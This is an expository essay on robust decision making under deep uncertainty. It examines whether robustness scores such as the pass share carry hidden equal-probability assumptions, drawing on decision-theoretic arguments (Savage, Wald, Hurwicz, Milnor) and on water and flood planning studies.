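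The choice of parameter can change the result. In the earlier example with two futures, X and Y tied at 50 per cent because X is good enough when p, the probability of F1, is at least one half, and Y is good enough when p is at most one half. Now suppose F1 happens only if two independent safeguards both fail, each with probability q, so that p = q². X is then good enough when q is at least 0.71. An analyst who gives equal weight to equal ranges of q therefore scores X at 29 per cent and Y at 71 per cent, although the policies and the possible values of p are the same as before.

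The voting analogy works best when the voters are people. Suppose five water agencies have different forecasts and will share the cost of a reservoir. If a plan does well enough on four of the forecasts, four agencies have reason to support it, and fairness is a good reason to give each agency one vote. But the score then measures agreement among the agencies. If three of them rely on the same hydrological model, their agreement is weak evidence that the plan would still do well enough if that model is wrong.

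Approval voting also has alternatives that need no threshold. An analyst could give a policy two points for each future in which it ranks first and one point for each in which it ranks second. In the original five-future example, A would score 6, C 5 and B 4. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the existence of such methods the greatest obstacle to their case for combining robustness with satisficing.

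### Finding failures instead of choosing a winner

Many RDM analysts would object that their main aim is to find out where a policy fails, not to choose one. They run the policy through thousands of futures, and any score is a by-product. In 2019 Lempert described RDM as "a decision support methodology designed to facilitate problem framing". Mogensen and Thorstad report that the philosopher Casey Helgeson made a similar distinction in 2020 between decision theorists, who mostly study how to choose once someone has set out the problem, and researchers on deep uncertainty, who mostly study how to set it out.

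In his 2025 chapter, Lempert calls the process "deliberation with analysis" and says it helps stakeholders learn and reach consensus. Conventional analysts first ask the parties to agree on the odds and then rank the options. In RDM, the parties start with a proposed policy and look for the conditions under which it fails, which they can do together even if they disagree about the odds.

This reply is convincing for findings about the conditions under which a plan fails. Suppose a dike holds if the sea rises by up to 1.4 metres and fails above that. Two analysts who sample sea levels differently will find that the dike holds in different shares of their scenarios, but both can find the boundary at 1.4 metres if they have enough runs on each side of it. Engineers can then discuss what it would cost to raise the boundary to 1.8 metres without mentioning a probability. The search doesn't require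 treating the included futures as equally likely, though it still depends on which futures the analyst includes. An analyst who stopped at 1.3 metres would find no failures.

When the city has to decide whether to pay for a higher dike, it will matter whether a rise of more than 1.4 metres is a remote possibility or a serious one. The analyst can leave that judgement to the city, or help by working out how likely such a rise would have to be to change the decision. This division of labour is sensible and lets the analysis proceed without probabilities, but it doesn't show that the city can decide without them.

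Analysts probably also can't display a ranking without encouraging people to follow it. Lempert himself wrote in 2002 that robustness and satisficing are "particularly appropriate" criteria under deep uncertainty, which is advice about how to choose. Mogensen and Thorstad think it would be a mistake to insist on a clean separation between framing a problem and choosing an option. Anyone who designs a decision aid needs some idea of what makes a decision good in order to know which results to emphasise.

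Suppose a water board that is short of time sees a chart of four reservoirs sorted by pass share. It may well pick the one at the top, even if the analysts insist they have made no recommendation. Analysts can reduce this risk by showing the results of several decision rules, as some RDM studies do. If the rules rank the reservoirs differently, the board can at least see that the order depends on the rule.

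Planners could also use the score as a screen. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that robust satisficing might be only a necessary condition for a rational choice, so planners could use other grounds to choose among the policies that meet it. A board might keep every reservoir that passes in at least 80 per cent of futures and then choose the cheapest. The exact ranking by score would no longer matter, but the board would reject a reservoir that passes in 79 per cent, even though a slightly different sample of futures might have lifted it to 80.

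### Equal weights as a rule of thumb

A defender can also admit to weighting the futures equally but deny believing that they are equally likely. Schwartz and colleagues warn that when people can't meaningfully specify probabilities, trying to maximise utility may be a form of self-deception. On this view, counting scenarios is more honest than inventing probabilities.

People do use equal weights in this way. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a rule called tallying, which they trace to work by the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan in 1974. To choose between two options, a person lists some cues, counts how many favour each option, and takes the option with more. In symbols, the value of option i is

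V(i) = Σⱼ tᵢⱼ

where tᵢⱼ is 1 if option i is better on cue j, −1 if it is worse, and 0 if there is no difference. A tenant might compare two flats on rent, commute, light and noise, and take the one that is better on three of the four. She need not believe that light matters as much as rent. She may simply not trust herself to set exact weights.

Mogensen and Thorstad point out that someone who tallies is, mathematically, maximising V, but that researchers do not usually think this makes tallying a maximising rule in any objectionable sense. A defender of the pass share can similarly argue that its equivalence to expected utility with equal odds is no evidence of what analysts believe. This seems right as a claim about psychology, since few analysts who run 1,611 futures would offer odds of 1,610 to 1 against each of them.

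The critic's objection doesn't depend on what the analyst believes, however. Equal odds are an as-if prior for the pass share, meaning a probability assignment under which the choice would maximise expected value, whether or not the chooser believes it. Suppose a city builds the high dike only because its analyst listed a large rise in sea level twice. The residents will pay the same for the dike whatever she believed. Treating the weights as a rule of thumb does change how she must justify them, because she then needs evidence that the rule works rather than evidence about the sea.

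There is some evidence of this kind for simple rules in general. Mogensen and Thorstad cite research by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues showing that rules that ignore some information can be more accurate than complex ones. When data are scarce, a person who estimates a separate weight for every cue will partly fit chance patterns in the sample, and the resulting errors can reduce accuracy more than using equal weights would. Researchers can test this by applying both rules to new cases and comparing their accuracy.

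Nobody can yet do the same for policies whose effects unfold over many decades. Lempert and his co-authors accepted in 2006 that the case for RDM must ultimately be empirical. But the evaluations that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss concern how decision makers use and perceive the tools today, and the long-run results are not available. There is plenty of evidence that traditional methods do badly under deep uncertainty, but it would support many alternatives equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad leave open that there may be indirect evidence for robust satisficing.

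The comparison with tallying is imperfect in another way. A sensible person includes a cue because she thinks it matters to the choice, and she can usually notice when two cues measure the same thing, such as monthly rent and annual rent. It is harder to notice when a thousand model runs contain too many versions of one kind of future. How much a future should matter to the choice also depends partly on how likely it is, and the rule of thumb was supposed to avoid that question.

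### Plausibility as a test of admission

Scenario planners often say that they select futures for their plausibility rather than their probability. In the simplest version, plausibility is a test that a future either passes or fails. A planner who includes five futures has claimed that each could happen without saying how likely any of them is.

In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire draws on the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle to support the use of plausibility. Shackle proposed measuring how surprised a person would be if something happened. Unlike probabilities, which must add up to 1, degrees of surprise don't need to add up to a fixed total. A planner can find a wet future and a dry one equally unsurprising, and she can add a third without becoming more surprised by the other two. She can also divide "high rise" into "high"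 and "very high" without having to find either one more surprising. Shackle's scale has degrees, so a yes-or-no test of plausibility needs a cut-off, but his approach explains how someone can take a future seriously without giving it a probability.

The same feature makes the scale unsuitable for a pass share. Degrees of surprise can't be added, so four unsurprising futures in which a policy succeeds don't together outweigh one unsurprising future in which it fails. A planner could use Shackle's theory to justify looking at the worst result that would not surprise her, which is close to maximin, but the theory gives her no reason to count the futures in which a policy succeeds.

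Choosing which scenarios to include already assumes something about likelihood. When Robalino and Lempert limited one economic input to between 0 and 0.1, they left out values such as 0.3, which are logically possible. Analysts have to leave out most of what could happen, and they usually do so because they think it too unlikely to matter to the decision. That judgement is hard to make without at least a rough idea of probability.

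But a rough idea of this sort is compatible with many different probabilities. Suppose the five futures in the earlier example are the only possible ones, and a planner admits a future only if its probability is at least 5 per cent. The remaining 75 percentage points could be divided among the five in any way. Policy A reaches 50 points in every future except F5, so its chance of success is between 20 and 95 per cent. Policy C reaches 50 points only in F1 and F2, so its chance is between 10 and 85 per cent. The pass shares of 80 and 40 per cent are much more precise than these ranges, and the extra precision comes from counting the futures equally, not from admitting them.

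People may not distinguish plausibility from probability. Derbyshire (2025) argues in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that both concepts depend on past outcomes and known possibilities. In a follow-up analysis for the same paper, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues found that participants interpreted the words "probable" and "plausible" similarly. If the people who build a scenario set also interpret them similarly, they may leave out the extreme futures they were supposed to consider. Readers might also take "succeeds in 80 per cent of plausible futures" to mean that the policy will probably succeed, though a finding about two words is only indirect evidence of how people read a percentage.

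Scenario researchers have found plausibility hard to define. Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call it a central quality criterion for scenarios, but still ask how it differs from probability, consistency and desirability, and how to evaluate it.

A defender might hope that success across the listed futures is also a sign of how a policy would cope with futures that nobody listed. Engineers build bridges to carry far more than the expected load, partly to allow for dangers they haven't thought of, and a high pass share might provide a similar margin of safety. Mogensen and Thorstad mention a version of this argument, in which robust policies are more likely to avoid catastrophe in unforeseen scenarios, but they are not sure whether to endorse it. The argument would work only if the unforeseen futures resembled the listed ones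 in the ways that affect whether a policy succeeds, and saying that robust policies are "more likely" to avoid catastrophe is already a claim about probability.

Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that planners should look for ways to combine plausibility and probability instead of choosing between them. For the dike, an analyst might use plausibility to decide which sea levels to test, report the level at which the dike fails, and then say, even roughly, how likely she thinks the sea is to reach that level.

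## The argument that probabilities are unavoidable and should be stated

Broome advised climate planners to "do your best with probabilities and values", as Mogensen and Thorstad quote him, although he accepts that the evidence does not single out one set of probabilities. A planner who declines to give probabilities for sea level will still build some dike, and on this view her choice will fit some probabilities and not others. If she writes her probabilities down, engineers and residents can dispute them as well as the dike.

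The claim that probabilities are unavoidable is broader than the critics' claim about the pass share, because it covers any sensible choice, whatever rule the planner used. Two theorems support it, one about single decisions and one about a person's preferences as a whole.

### When a choice fits some probabilities

The theorem about single decisions, known as the complete class result, uses mixtures of policies. Mixing policies means choosing among them at random with fixed odds, for example by flipping a coin. In each future, the mixture's payoff is the average of the policies' payoffs, weighted by those odds. A policy or mixture strictly dominates another if its payoff is higher in every future.

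Suppose there are finitely many policies and futures, and no mixture strictly dominates policy x. Then there are probabilities p₁ to pₙ for the futures such that, for every available policy y,

p₁f(x, s₁) + … + pₙf(x, sₙ) ≥ p₁f(y, s₁) + … + pₙf(y, sₙ).

At least one prior (a probability assignment that someone brings to a decision) gives x the highest expected value.

With two futures, the proof needs only a graph. Plot each policy as a point, with its payoff in F1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff in F2 on the vertical axis. The mixtures fill in the shape between the points. Everything that would pay more than x in both futures lies above and to the right of x. If no mixture lies there, a straight line through x can separate that region from the shape. The line has the equation

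p₁ × (payoff in F1) + p₂ × (payoff in F2) = constant.

Neither p₁ nor p₂ can be negative, since the line would then cut into the region above and to the right of x. Once we scale them to add up to 1, they are the probabilities we wanted. With more than two futures, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line.

The general form of the result comes from statistics. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, studied procedures for making decisions from data, where each procedure's risk depends on an unknown quantity. He showed that, under weak conditions, for any procedure there is one that minimises expected risk under some prior and whose risk is never higher, whatever the value of the unknown quantity. A statistician can therefore consider only procedures that minimise expected risk under some prior without having to accept a higher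 risk.

Policy B in the earlier example, which pays 45 points in all five futures, shows how little a single choice can reveal. B is best if the planner is certain of F5, where A pays 10 and C pays 30. It is also best if she gives F3 and F4 a combined probability of 0.7 and F5 the remaining 0.3. C is then worth 37 points, while A is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 and ties with B. In general, B is best or joint best whenever

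P(F5) ≥ 0.3 and P(F1) + P(F2) ≤ 0.1 + 0.2 × P(F5).

Someone who knows only that the planner chose B and that she maximises expected points can rule out equal odds, which would give F5 a probability of only 0.2. But infinitely many priors remain, and they differ in almost every other respect. One of them treats F5 as certain, which nobody facing deep uncertainty would defend.

### The least favourable prior

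A planner who uses maximin looks only at worst results, but a prior can still be attached to her choice. A least favourable prior is the set of probabilities an opponent would choose to make the planner's best available expected value as low as possible. In the five-future example, the opponent can't push that value below 45, because B yields 45 in every future. Any prior that satisfies the two conditions above holds it at 45, so the least favourable prior isn't unique.

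If the planner can mix policies, the highest average payoff she can guarantee always equals the best expected value she can get under a least favourable prior, meaning the scenario probabilities that make that best value as low as possible. A maximin planner therefore acts as if those were the probabilities.

Those odds depend on what the policies pay, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the planner's beliefs. Policies X and Y, for example, pay (10, 0) and (0, 10) in F1 and F2. The least favourable probability of F1 is one half, which gives each policy an expected value of 5. If an engineer improves X so that it pays 20 in F1, the least favourable probability of F1 drops to one third, which gives each policy an expected value of about 6.7. A human enemy might respond to a better flood pump by attacking somewhere else, but a better pump doesn't make a river less likely to flood.

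### A choice that fits no probabilities

The claim that every sensible choice fits some prior fails in a small example. Suppose we add to the original X and Y a cautious policy W that yields 4 in both futures. Let p be the probability of F1.

| Policy | F1 | F2 | Worst result | Largest regret | Futures with at least 4 points | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 of 2 | 10p |
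| Y | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 of 2 | 10(1 − p) |
| W | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 of 2 | 4 |

W ranks first under maximin, minimax regret and a pass share with a threshold of 4. But no probability p of F1 gives W the highest expected value, because either p or 1 − p is at least one half, so X or Y always has an expected value of at least 5.

Choosing W isn't foolish, since neither X nor Y pays more than W in both futures, and W is the only policy that guarantees anything. But the theorem doesn't apply to W, because a mixture of X and Y dominates it. If the planner tosses a fair coin between X and Y, her average payoff is 5 in both F1 and F2. Once the coin toss is an option, she will prefer it to W under maximin, because it guarantees an average of 5, and under minimax regret, because its average regret is 5 in each future and W's is 6.

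The argument therefore depends on whether a planner should count the coin toss as an option. One objection is that the city never receives the average of 5, only 10 or 0. A water board that had tossed a coin between two flood defences would have trouble justifying the choice to the residents who got nothing. Nor can the board always get the average by building half of each, since half a dike gives no protection, even though half a solar farm may give half the power.

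A supporter of expected value will answer that the objection misunderstands the numbers. If the payoffs are utilities in the usual sense, a payoff of 5 is by definition as good as an even chance of 10 or 0. A planner who prefers a certain 4 to that gamble has therefore given 4 too low a number. If 4 points are enough to keep the taps running and 0 points are not, 4 points might deserve a utility of 9. W then has the highest expected utility for any p between 0.1 and 0.9.

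This is a good answer, but it means that a critic can infer probabilities from a choice only if they already know the chooser's values. Someone who chooses W either doesn't maximise expected value or has utilities that differ from the points in the table. If her utilities are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, which match a pass share, W is best under every prior, so a critic can't infer from her choice how likely she thinks F1 is.

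### Savage's representation theorem

Savage tried to derive probabilities and utilities together. He considered a person's preferences among all possible acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and proposed seven postulates for these preferences. One is that the person can rank any two acts and that her ranking is transitive. Another, often called the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, her preference between them should depend only on their consequences if the event occurs.

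Savage defined probability by preferences between bets. If a planner would rather bet on the sea rising by more than a metre than bet against it, for the same prize, she counts as thinking the rise more likely than not. A further postulate ensures that the states can be divided finely enough to turn such comparisons into numbers. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven of his postulates always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, given exactly one probability assignment and a utility function that is fixed apart from its zero and its unit.

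If planners ought to satisfy the postulates, a rational planner has probabilities even if she says she has none. But somebody who believes in deep uncertainty has reasons to reject the postulates. She may be unable to rank two reservoirs when climate models conflict, and she may deny that this makes them equally good.

Daniel Ellsberg described a challenge to the sure-thing principle in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse, so no single prior fits both. The two pairs of bets differ only in the payoff for drawing yellow, which is the same for both bets within each pair. Savage's supporters regard the pattern as a mistake.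 Others think it reasonable to prefer known odds, and Savage's theorem can't settle the dispute because it assumes the sure-thing principle.

Another argument for probabilities, which doesn't depend on Savage's postulates, is that a planner needs some way to value information. In a 1954 example from Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak, someone has to guess how a coin of unknown bias will land, winning $10 if right and losing $10 if wrong. Before guessing, she can pay to see the coin tossed. Under maximin she won't pay anything to see a toss, because in the worst case the coin is fair and earlier tosses are useless.

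If she gives equal probability to every possible bias, then after one toss the chance that the next will match it is two thirds, and a guess based on that toss is worth $3.33 on average. She will therefore pay a cent to see the toss. Similarly, a water board that followed maximin strictly could refuse to buy a cheap river gauge. But this counts against maximin more than against doing without a prior. Minimax regret also uses no prior, and a person who follows it buys about twenty tosses in a version of the problem where each costs a cent.

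### Having a prior and acting as if you had one

People who say probabilities are unavoidable can mean that a prior represents the planner's choice, that it describes her beliefs, or that she ought to have one. These claims need different kinds of support.

An analyst can determine mathematically whether a prior can represent a choice. Given the policies, the futures, the utilities and whether the planner can toss a coin, the analyst only has to check whether any probabilities satisfy the inequality. Some do for B, but none do for W unless we change the utilities.

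Evidence that the planner believes a prior has to come from what she says and from her other decisions. Suppose a board chooses B, and someone offers it an insurance contract that costs 10 points and pays 100 if F5 occurs. Every prior that fits B gives F5 a probability of at least 0.3, so under any of them the contract is worth at least 30 points. A board that values each point equally and still turns down the contract doesn't hold any of those priors.

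Gustafsson makes a similar point about his options (2, 1) and (1, 2). A planner who uses maximin, minimax regret or the Hurwicz rule will be indifferent between them, just as she would be if she thought the states equally likely. It doesn't follow that she will act as if the states were equally likely in other decisions.

Asking people directly is also difficult, because their answers to hypothetical bets often imply probabilities that don't add up to 1. Savage's followers would have them notice the inconsistency and revise their answers. The revised figures may be useful, but it is hard to say whether people already held those opinions or formed them while revising.

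The claim that a planner ought to have a prior needs either an argument about rationality, such as a defence of Savage's postulates, or evidence that people who use probabilities make better decisions. For plans with effects over many decades, nobody yet has such evidence for using either probabilities or rules of thumb.

Broome's advice to do one's best may still be sound without such evidence, because residents can't challenge a judgement they don't know about. A board that rejects a high dike because it thinks a large rise is unlikely should therefore tell residents how unlikely it thinks the rise is. This argument for openness is strong, but it applies only to probabilities that people actually use, so it is no reason for a board that chose B to announce that it is certain of F5.

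### Stating a range

A planner who has opinions about likelihood but no exact figures can state a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar. Mogensen and Thorstad report that it uses five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, and a ten-point likelihood scale in which each term corresponds to a range of probabilities. Residents can dispute a range as easily as a single number, and the planner doesn't have to claim more precision than she has.

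She also needs a rule for choosing when different probabilities in the range favour different policies. Suppose the probability of F1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 and the options are X, Y and W. The expected values of X and Y can each be anywhere from 3 to 7, while the expected value of W is always 4.

| Rule | What the planner does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | Ranks policies by their lowest expected value in the range | W |
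| Hurwicz, with weight α on the highest expected value and 1 − α on the lowest | Ranks policies by 3 + 4α for X and Y, and 4 for W | X or Y if α is above one quarter, W if it is below |
| Liberal rule | Permits any policy that is best under at least one probability in the range | X and Y |
| Maximality | Rejects a policy only if one other policy is better under every probability in the range | X, Y and W |

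Under maximality, the planner keeps W because X is worse than W when p is below 0.4 and Y is worse when p is above 0.6. She would reject W if she could toss a coin between X and Y, since the coin toss is worth 5 throughout the range. Maximin expected utility leads her to choose W even though W isn't best under any of the probabilities she accepts. A planner can therefore state probabilities and still make a choice that no single prior supports.

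An advantage of ranges is that evidence can change the decision gradually. A planner who knows nothing about p has a range from 0 to 1, and maximin expected utility gives her the same ranking as ordinary maximin. If research narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, the lowest expected values of X and Y rise to 4.5 and she no longer chooses W. When the range shrinks to a single figure, she is maximising expected value, as Broome recommends. Maximin expected utility also accounts for the bets on Ellsberg's urn. The chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of black could be zero. The chance of "black or yellow" is exactly two thirds, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as one third.

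One drawback of a range is that its ends are exact numbers too. A planner who can't say whether the probability is 0.4 or 0.5 may find it no easier to say why the range stops at 0.3 rather than 0.25. She could give the doubtful figures less weight, but then she needs a second-order probability, which raises the same problems as before.

Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate their complaint about the power of extreme forecasts with two tax policies. The policies do about equally well when markets work and equally badly when markets fail severely, but one does much better when markets fail moderately. Suppose that policy scores 50 when markets work, 50 when they fail moderately and 10 when they fail severely, while the other scores 51, 12 and 11. If the range includes every prior over these futures, the other policy has both the higher maximum and the higher minimum expected utility. A planner who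 uses maximin expected utility or the Hurwicz version will choose it, giving up 38 points under moderate failure to gain one in each of the other futures.

Ranges can also lead to poor results over a series of decisions. Suppose a bet loses 4 points in F1 and wins 5 in F2. At p = 0.7 its expected value is −1.3, so a planner who uses maximin expected utility turns it down. She turns down the reverse bet, which wins 5 in F1 and loses 4 in F2, for the same reason. Together, the two bets would have earned her one point for certain. She can avoid this by judging the bets together, but a government that approves projects department by department may not do so.

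The liberal rule and maximality avoid some of these problems by leaving more options open. A planner who is permitted to choose X, Y or W has learned only that her probabilities don't rule any of them out.

Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann suggested a different compromise in 1952. The planner uses her best single prior, but only among policies whose worst loss is tolerable. Others can then inspect both her probabilities and the limit she sets on how far to trust them. In the five-future example, if she gives F3 and F4 35 per cent each and the other three futures 10 per cent each, the expected values are 55 for A, 49 for C and 45 for B. If she can't tolerate a result below 30, she rejects A, which yields only 10 in F5, and chooses C.

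### Listing the same future twice

If the weights in a robustness measure come only from the list of futures, repeating a future should change the result. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum, examined which general conditions decision rules satisfy. The version he published in 1954 includes a condition he called column duplication, under which adding an exact copy of a listed future should not change the ranking of the policies. Gustafsson recommends giving up this assumption.

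Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule satisfy the condition, since copying a future can't change any policy's best result, worst result or largest regret. The Laplace rule doesn't satisfy it, and the five-future example shows the difference if the analyst lists F5 six times instead of once.

| Measure | Preferred with F5 listed once | Preferred with F5 listed six times |
|---|---|---|
| Pass share | A | A |
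| Mean | C | B |
| Maximin | B | B |
| Minimax regret | C | C |
| Hurwicz, α = ½ | C | C |

The six copies give F5 60 per cent of the weight in the mean, as if the analyst had assigned it that probability. A still ranks first on pass share, though its score falls from 80 to 40 per cent, whereas in the dike example a single copy broke a tie.

Starr's domain criterion is also sensitive to copies. X and Y tied for first against Z, which has a payoff of 6 in both futures. If the analyst lists F2 twice and again gives every probability assignment equal weight, X is best on 16 per cent of the assignments, Y on 64 and Z on 20. Y now ranks first alone because the copy has reduced the average probability of F1 from one half to one third.

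A defender of robustness might conclude that planners should use only rules that satisfy Milnor's condition. Leonid Hurwicz found in 1951 how much that would cost them. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof, which begins with four assumptions:

- The planner's preferences are transitive.
- She never ranks an option lower for paying at least as much in every future, and she prefers an option that pays more in every future.
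- She doesn't care which futures receive which payoffs.
- Merging two futures makes no difference if neither option distinguishes between them.

The planner compares (0, 10, 10) with (10, 0, 0). Each option gives the same result in the second and third futures, so she can merge those futures and compare (0, 10) with (10, 0). These are rearrangements of each other, so she is indifferent. But (10, 0, 0) is also a rearrangement of (0, 0, 10). She must therefore be indifferent between (0, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 10). Any option with 0 in the first future, 10 in the third and a result between them in the second is equally good, so only the best and worst results can matter.

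With a hundred futures, a policy that succeeds in 99 and fails in one is then no better than a policy that fails in those 99 and succeeds in the other. Most people find this absurd, presumably because they think the true future is more likely to be among the 99. Hurwicz would have replied that someone in complete ignorance can't even say that. If he is right, anyone who objects to the tie is relying on a judgement about likelihood. This is better evidence that probabilities are unavoidable than the complete class result is, because it explains why counting futures seemed reasonable. A reader commenting on the 2020 post makes much the same argument, that without probabilities there is no principled way to weight the middle cases.

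A planner can weight all of a policy's results without a prior, though. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes a rule that gives one weight to a policy's worst result, another to its second worst, and so on up to the best. Like the α in the Hurwicz rule, these weights belong to ranks, not futures. If the worse of two results gets a weight of 0.7 and the better gets 0.3, X and Y each score 3. No prior could produce those scores, because the expected values of X and Y add up to 10 under any prior. But if the middle ranks count, the planner has to give up one of Hurwicz's four assumptions, the one about merging futures. Adding copies of a future can then change her ranking of policies, even though she has no prior.

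Even rules that ignore copies are sensitive to other changes that seem irrelevant. Another of Milnor's conditions is that the ranking should not change if every policy's payoff in one future rises by the same amount. If the government promises 40 extra points in F5 whatever the planner does, the worst results become 50 for A, 45 for B and 40 for C, and a maximin planner switches from B to A. The Laplace rule and minimax regret satisfy this condition, but the Hurwicz rule doesn't. The minimax regret ranking can, however, change when a losing policy is added.

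Maximin also depends heavily on whether the list includes a catastrophe in which every policy does worse than any policy does in the other futures. If it does, maximin compares policies only by their results in the catastrophe. Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that Milnor's axioms lead to maximin if the payoffs possible in different futures overlap, but that if some futures are always worse than all the others, a planner can ignore them without violating the axioms. She has to decide whether the catastrophe should count, and it is hard to see how she could do so without asking how likely the catastrophe is.

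## How the choice of scenarios changes the result: evidence from water and climate planning

Besides deciding whether to include a catastrophe, an analyst building a scenario set chooses how wide a range to give each input, where in that range to concentrate the runs, and whether the inputs can vary independently. RDM and several related methods treat these choices as harmless if the runs cover a wide enough range evenly. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* (Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues, 2022) calls this assumption scenario neutrality.

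If the assumption holds, planners can largely ignore the dispute over hidden probabilities, because other weights on the futures would lead them to the same policy. If it fails, somebody has to justify the sample. But a stable ranking doesn't show that a measure assigns no weights. In the earlier example, A passed in every future where C did, so A's pass share couldn't fall below C's under any weighting.

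### Same futures, different measures

Rankings can also change because an analyst switches measures. McPhail and colleagues tested this with fixed futures in their three water cases. For Adelaide, they used 125 futures, which combined emissions pathways with climate models, and 72 plans for adding desalination plants, rainwater tanks and stormwater harvesting. For Lake Como, they used 28 climate projections and 19 rules for releasing water. The third case was the Waas, an invented river based on part of the Rhine delta, with 3,000 futures and 11 flood-protection plans.

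For every pair of policies, they checked whether two measures put the pair in the same order. Some of the results are below, as percentages of pairs on which the measures agreed. Maximax ranks policies by their best result, and peakedness describes the shape of the spread of a policy's results.

| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
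|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and minimax regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Mean and Hurwicz | 90 | 95 | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Mean and maximin | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Maximin and maximax | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Mean and peakedness | 9 | 45 | 24 | 40 | 47 |

The mean gives every future the same weight and minimax regret gives futures no fixed weights, yet the two measures agreed on the order of at least 89 per cent of pairs of policies in every case. A planner in Adelaide who distrusted the equal weights could have switched to minimax regret and kept most of the ranking. The low agreement with peakedness is unsurprising, because peakedness measures the shape of a policy's results, which can be the same whether the results are good or bad.

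The low figure for maximin in Adelaide has a simpler explanation, which is that many of the plans do not meet demand in a single year of their worst futures, so maximin ranks them equal. If one measure ties two plans and another separates them, the pair counts as a disagreement. The 41 per cent therefore doesn't mean that maximin reversed the order of the other 59 per cent of pairs.

McPhail and colleagues left the pass share out of this comparison, so the figures don't show how often it would agree with measures that don't count futures. They included it in a later study, in which they also varied the futures.

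### Same measures, different futures

*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) uses the Lake Problem, a standard invented case in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Cutting pollution costs money, but too much pollution can push the lake past a tipping point. The researchers scored each policy separately on the highest phosphorus concentration, the share of time that pollution stays below a critical level, and economic benefit.

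Five inputs were uncertain, including how fast the lake removes pollution naturally. The researchers generated 18,000 futures in sets of 20 to 100, using three sampling patterns. The first covers the inputs' ranges evenly. The second clusters the futures around four contrasting possibilities, as many climate studies do. The third combines the inputs' values in order from best to worst, so the most favourable values occur together, as do the least favourable. They compared 4,611 policies on eleven measures.

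Changing the pattern generally changed the scores by more than 10 per cent but usually had little effect on the rankings. The number of futures in a set also had little effect. The main exceptions were measures of the shape of a policy's results, such as peakedness. Maximax also gave unstable rankings for the share of time below the critical level, because almost every policy reaches 100 per cent in some favourable future. Most policies therefore tie, and a tiny change in one score can change the order.

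This is good evidence that the sample sometimes matters little, including for the pass share, but the setup of the case probably helps explain the result. Releasing less pollution lowers the phosphorus concentration whatever the lake is like, so many pairs of policies should rank in the same order in nearly every future. No choice of weights could then reverse them. The order is more likely to differ between futures when one score combines the cost of cutting pollution with the benefit to the lake.

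The researchers also compared whole rankings, while a planner cares mostly about the top. Apart from an adjustment for ties, their statistic, Kendall's rank correlation, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ equals 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. With 4,611 policies, there are about 10.6 million pairs to compare. If the policy in 500th place jumped to first and the others kept their order, the town would have a new preferred policy, but only 499 pairs would reverse and τ would still be above 0.999. McPhail and colleagues infer from the similar rankings that planners would reach similar decisions, but they add that the specific results probably apply only to this case.

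They also describe a 2012 experiment in which Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau compared a fixed plan for an airport with one that adapts as demand changes. The fixed plan did better across a narrow range of future demand, and the adaptive plan did better across a wide range. This makes sense if flexibility costs money and helps only when demand is far from what planners expected. How far demand might stray is a question about likelihood, which the analyst partly answers by setting the range.

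### Same runs, different weights

The most direct test is to keep the policies, model and runs the same and change only the weight given to each run. Ciullo and colleagues did this for flood defences on the lower Po River in northern Italy. They treated the water level at which a levee fails as deeply uncertain because an unexpected weakness can cause a breach, as in 2014, when animal burrows caused a levee on the Secchia, a tributary of the Po, to fail during a minor flood.

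The researchers ran their model 4,500 times, using floods with a 0.2 per cent chance of occurring in any year. At each of 52 stretches of levee, they varied the breach level evenly between the top of the levee and two metres below it. Five protected areas flooded. For each area, they compared doing nothing with raising the levees or strengthening them at seven critical stretches. A run counted as a pass if damage to the area stayed below a threshold, set so that damage would exceed it in about a quarter of runs if nothing were done. Doing nothing therefore scores about 0.75 by design.

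The researchers then replaced the even spread with fifteen other distributions. Each one clusters the breach levels around a different point, from 0.6 to 1.3 metres below the top of the levee. If h is the density used to draw the runs and f is the density the analyst now wants to try, the new score is

weighted pass share = (1/n) × Σ u(x, sᵢ) × f(sᵢ)/h(sᵢ),

where u is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A run that the new distribution makes twice as likely counts twice. If f and h are the same, every run counts once and the formula gives the ordinary pass share.

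| Flooded area | Strengthen | Raise | Do nothing | First with the even spread | First with the fifteen alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Strengthen | Strengthen in all |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Strengthen | Raise in all |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.74 | Raise | Raise in all |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.74 | Raise | Raise if levees are weak, do nothing if strong |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 | Do nothing | Raise if levees are weak, do nothing if strong |

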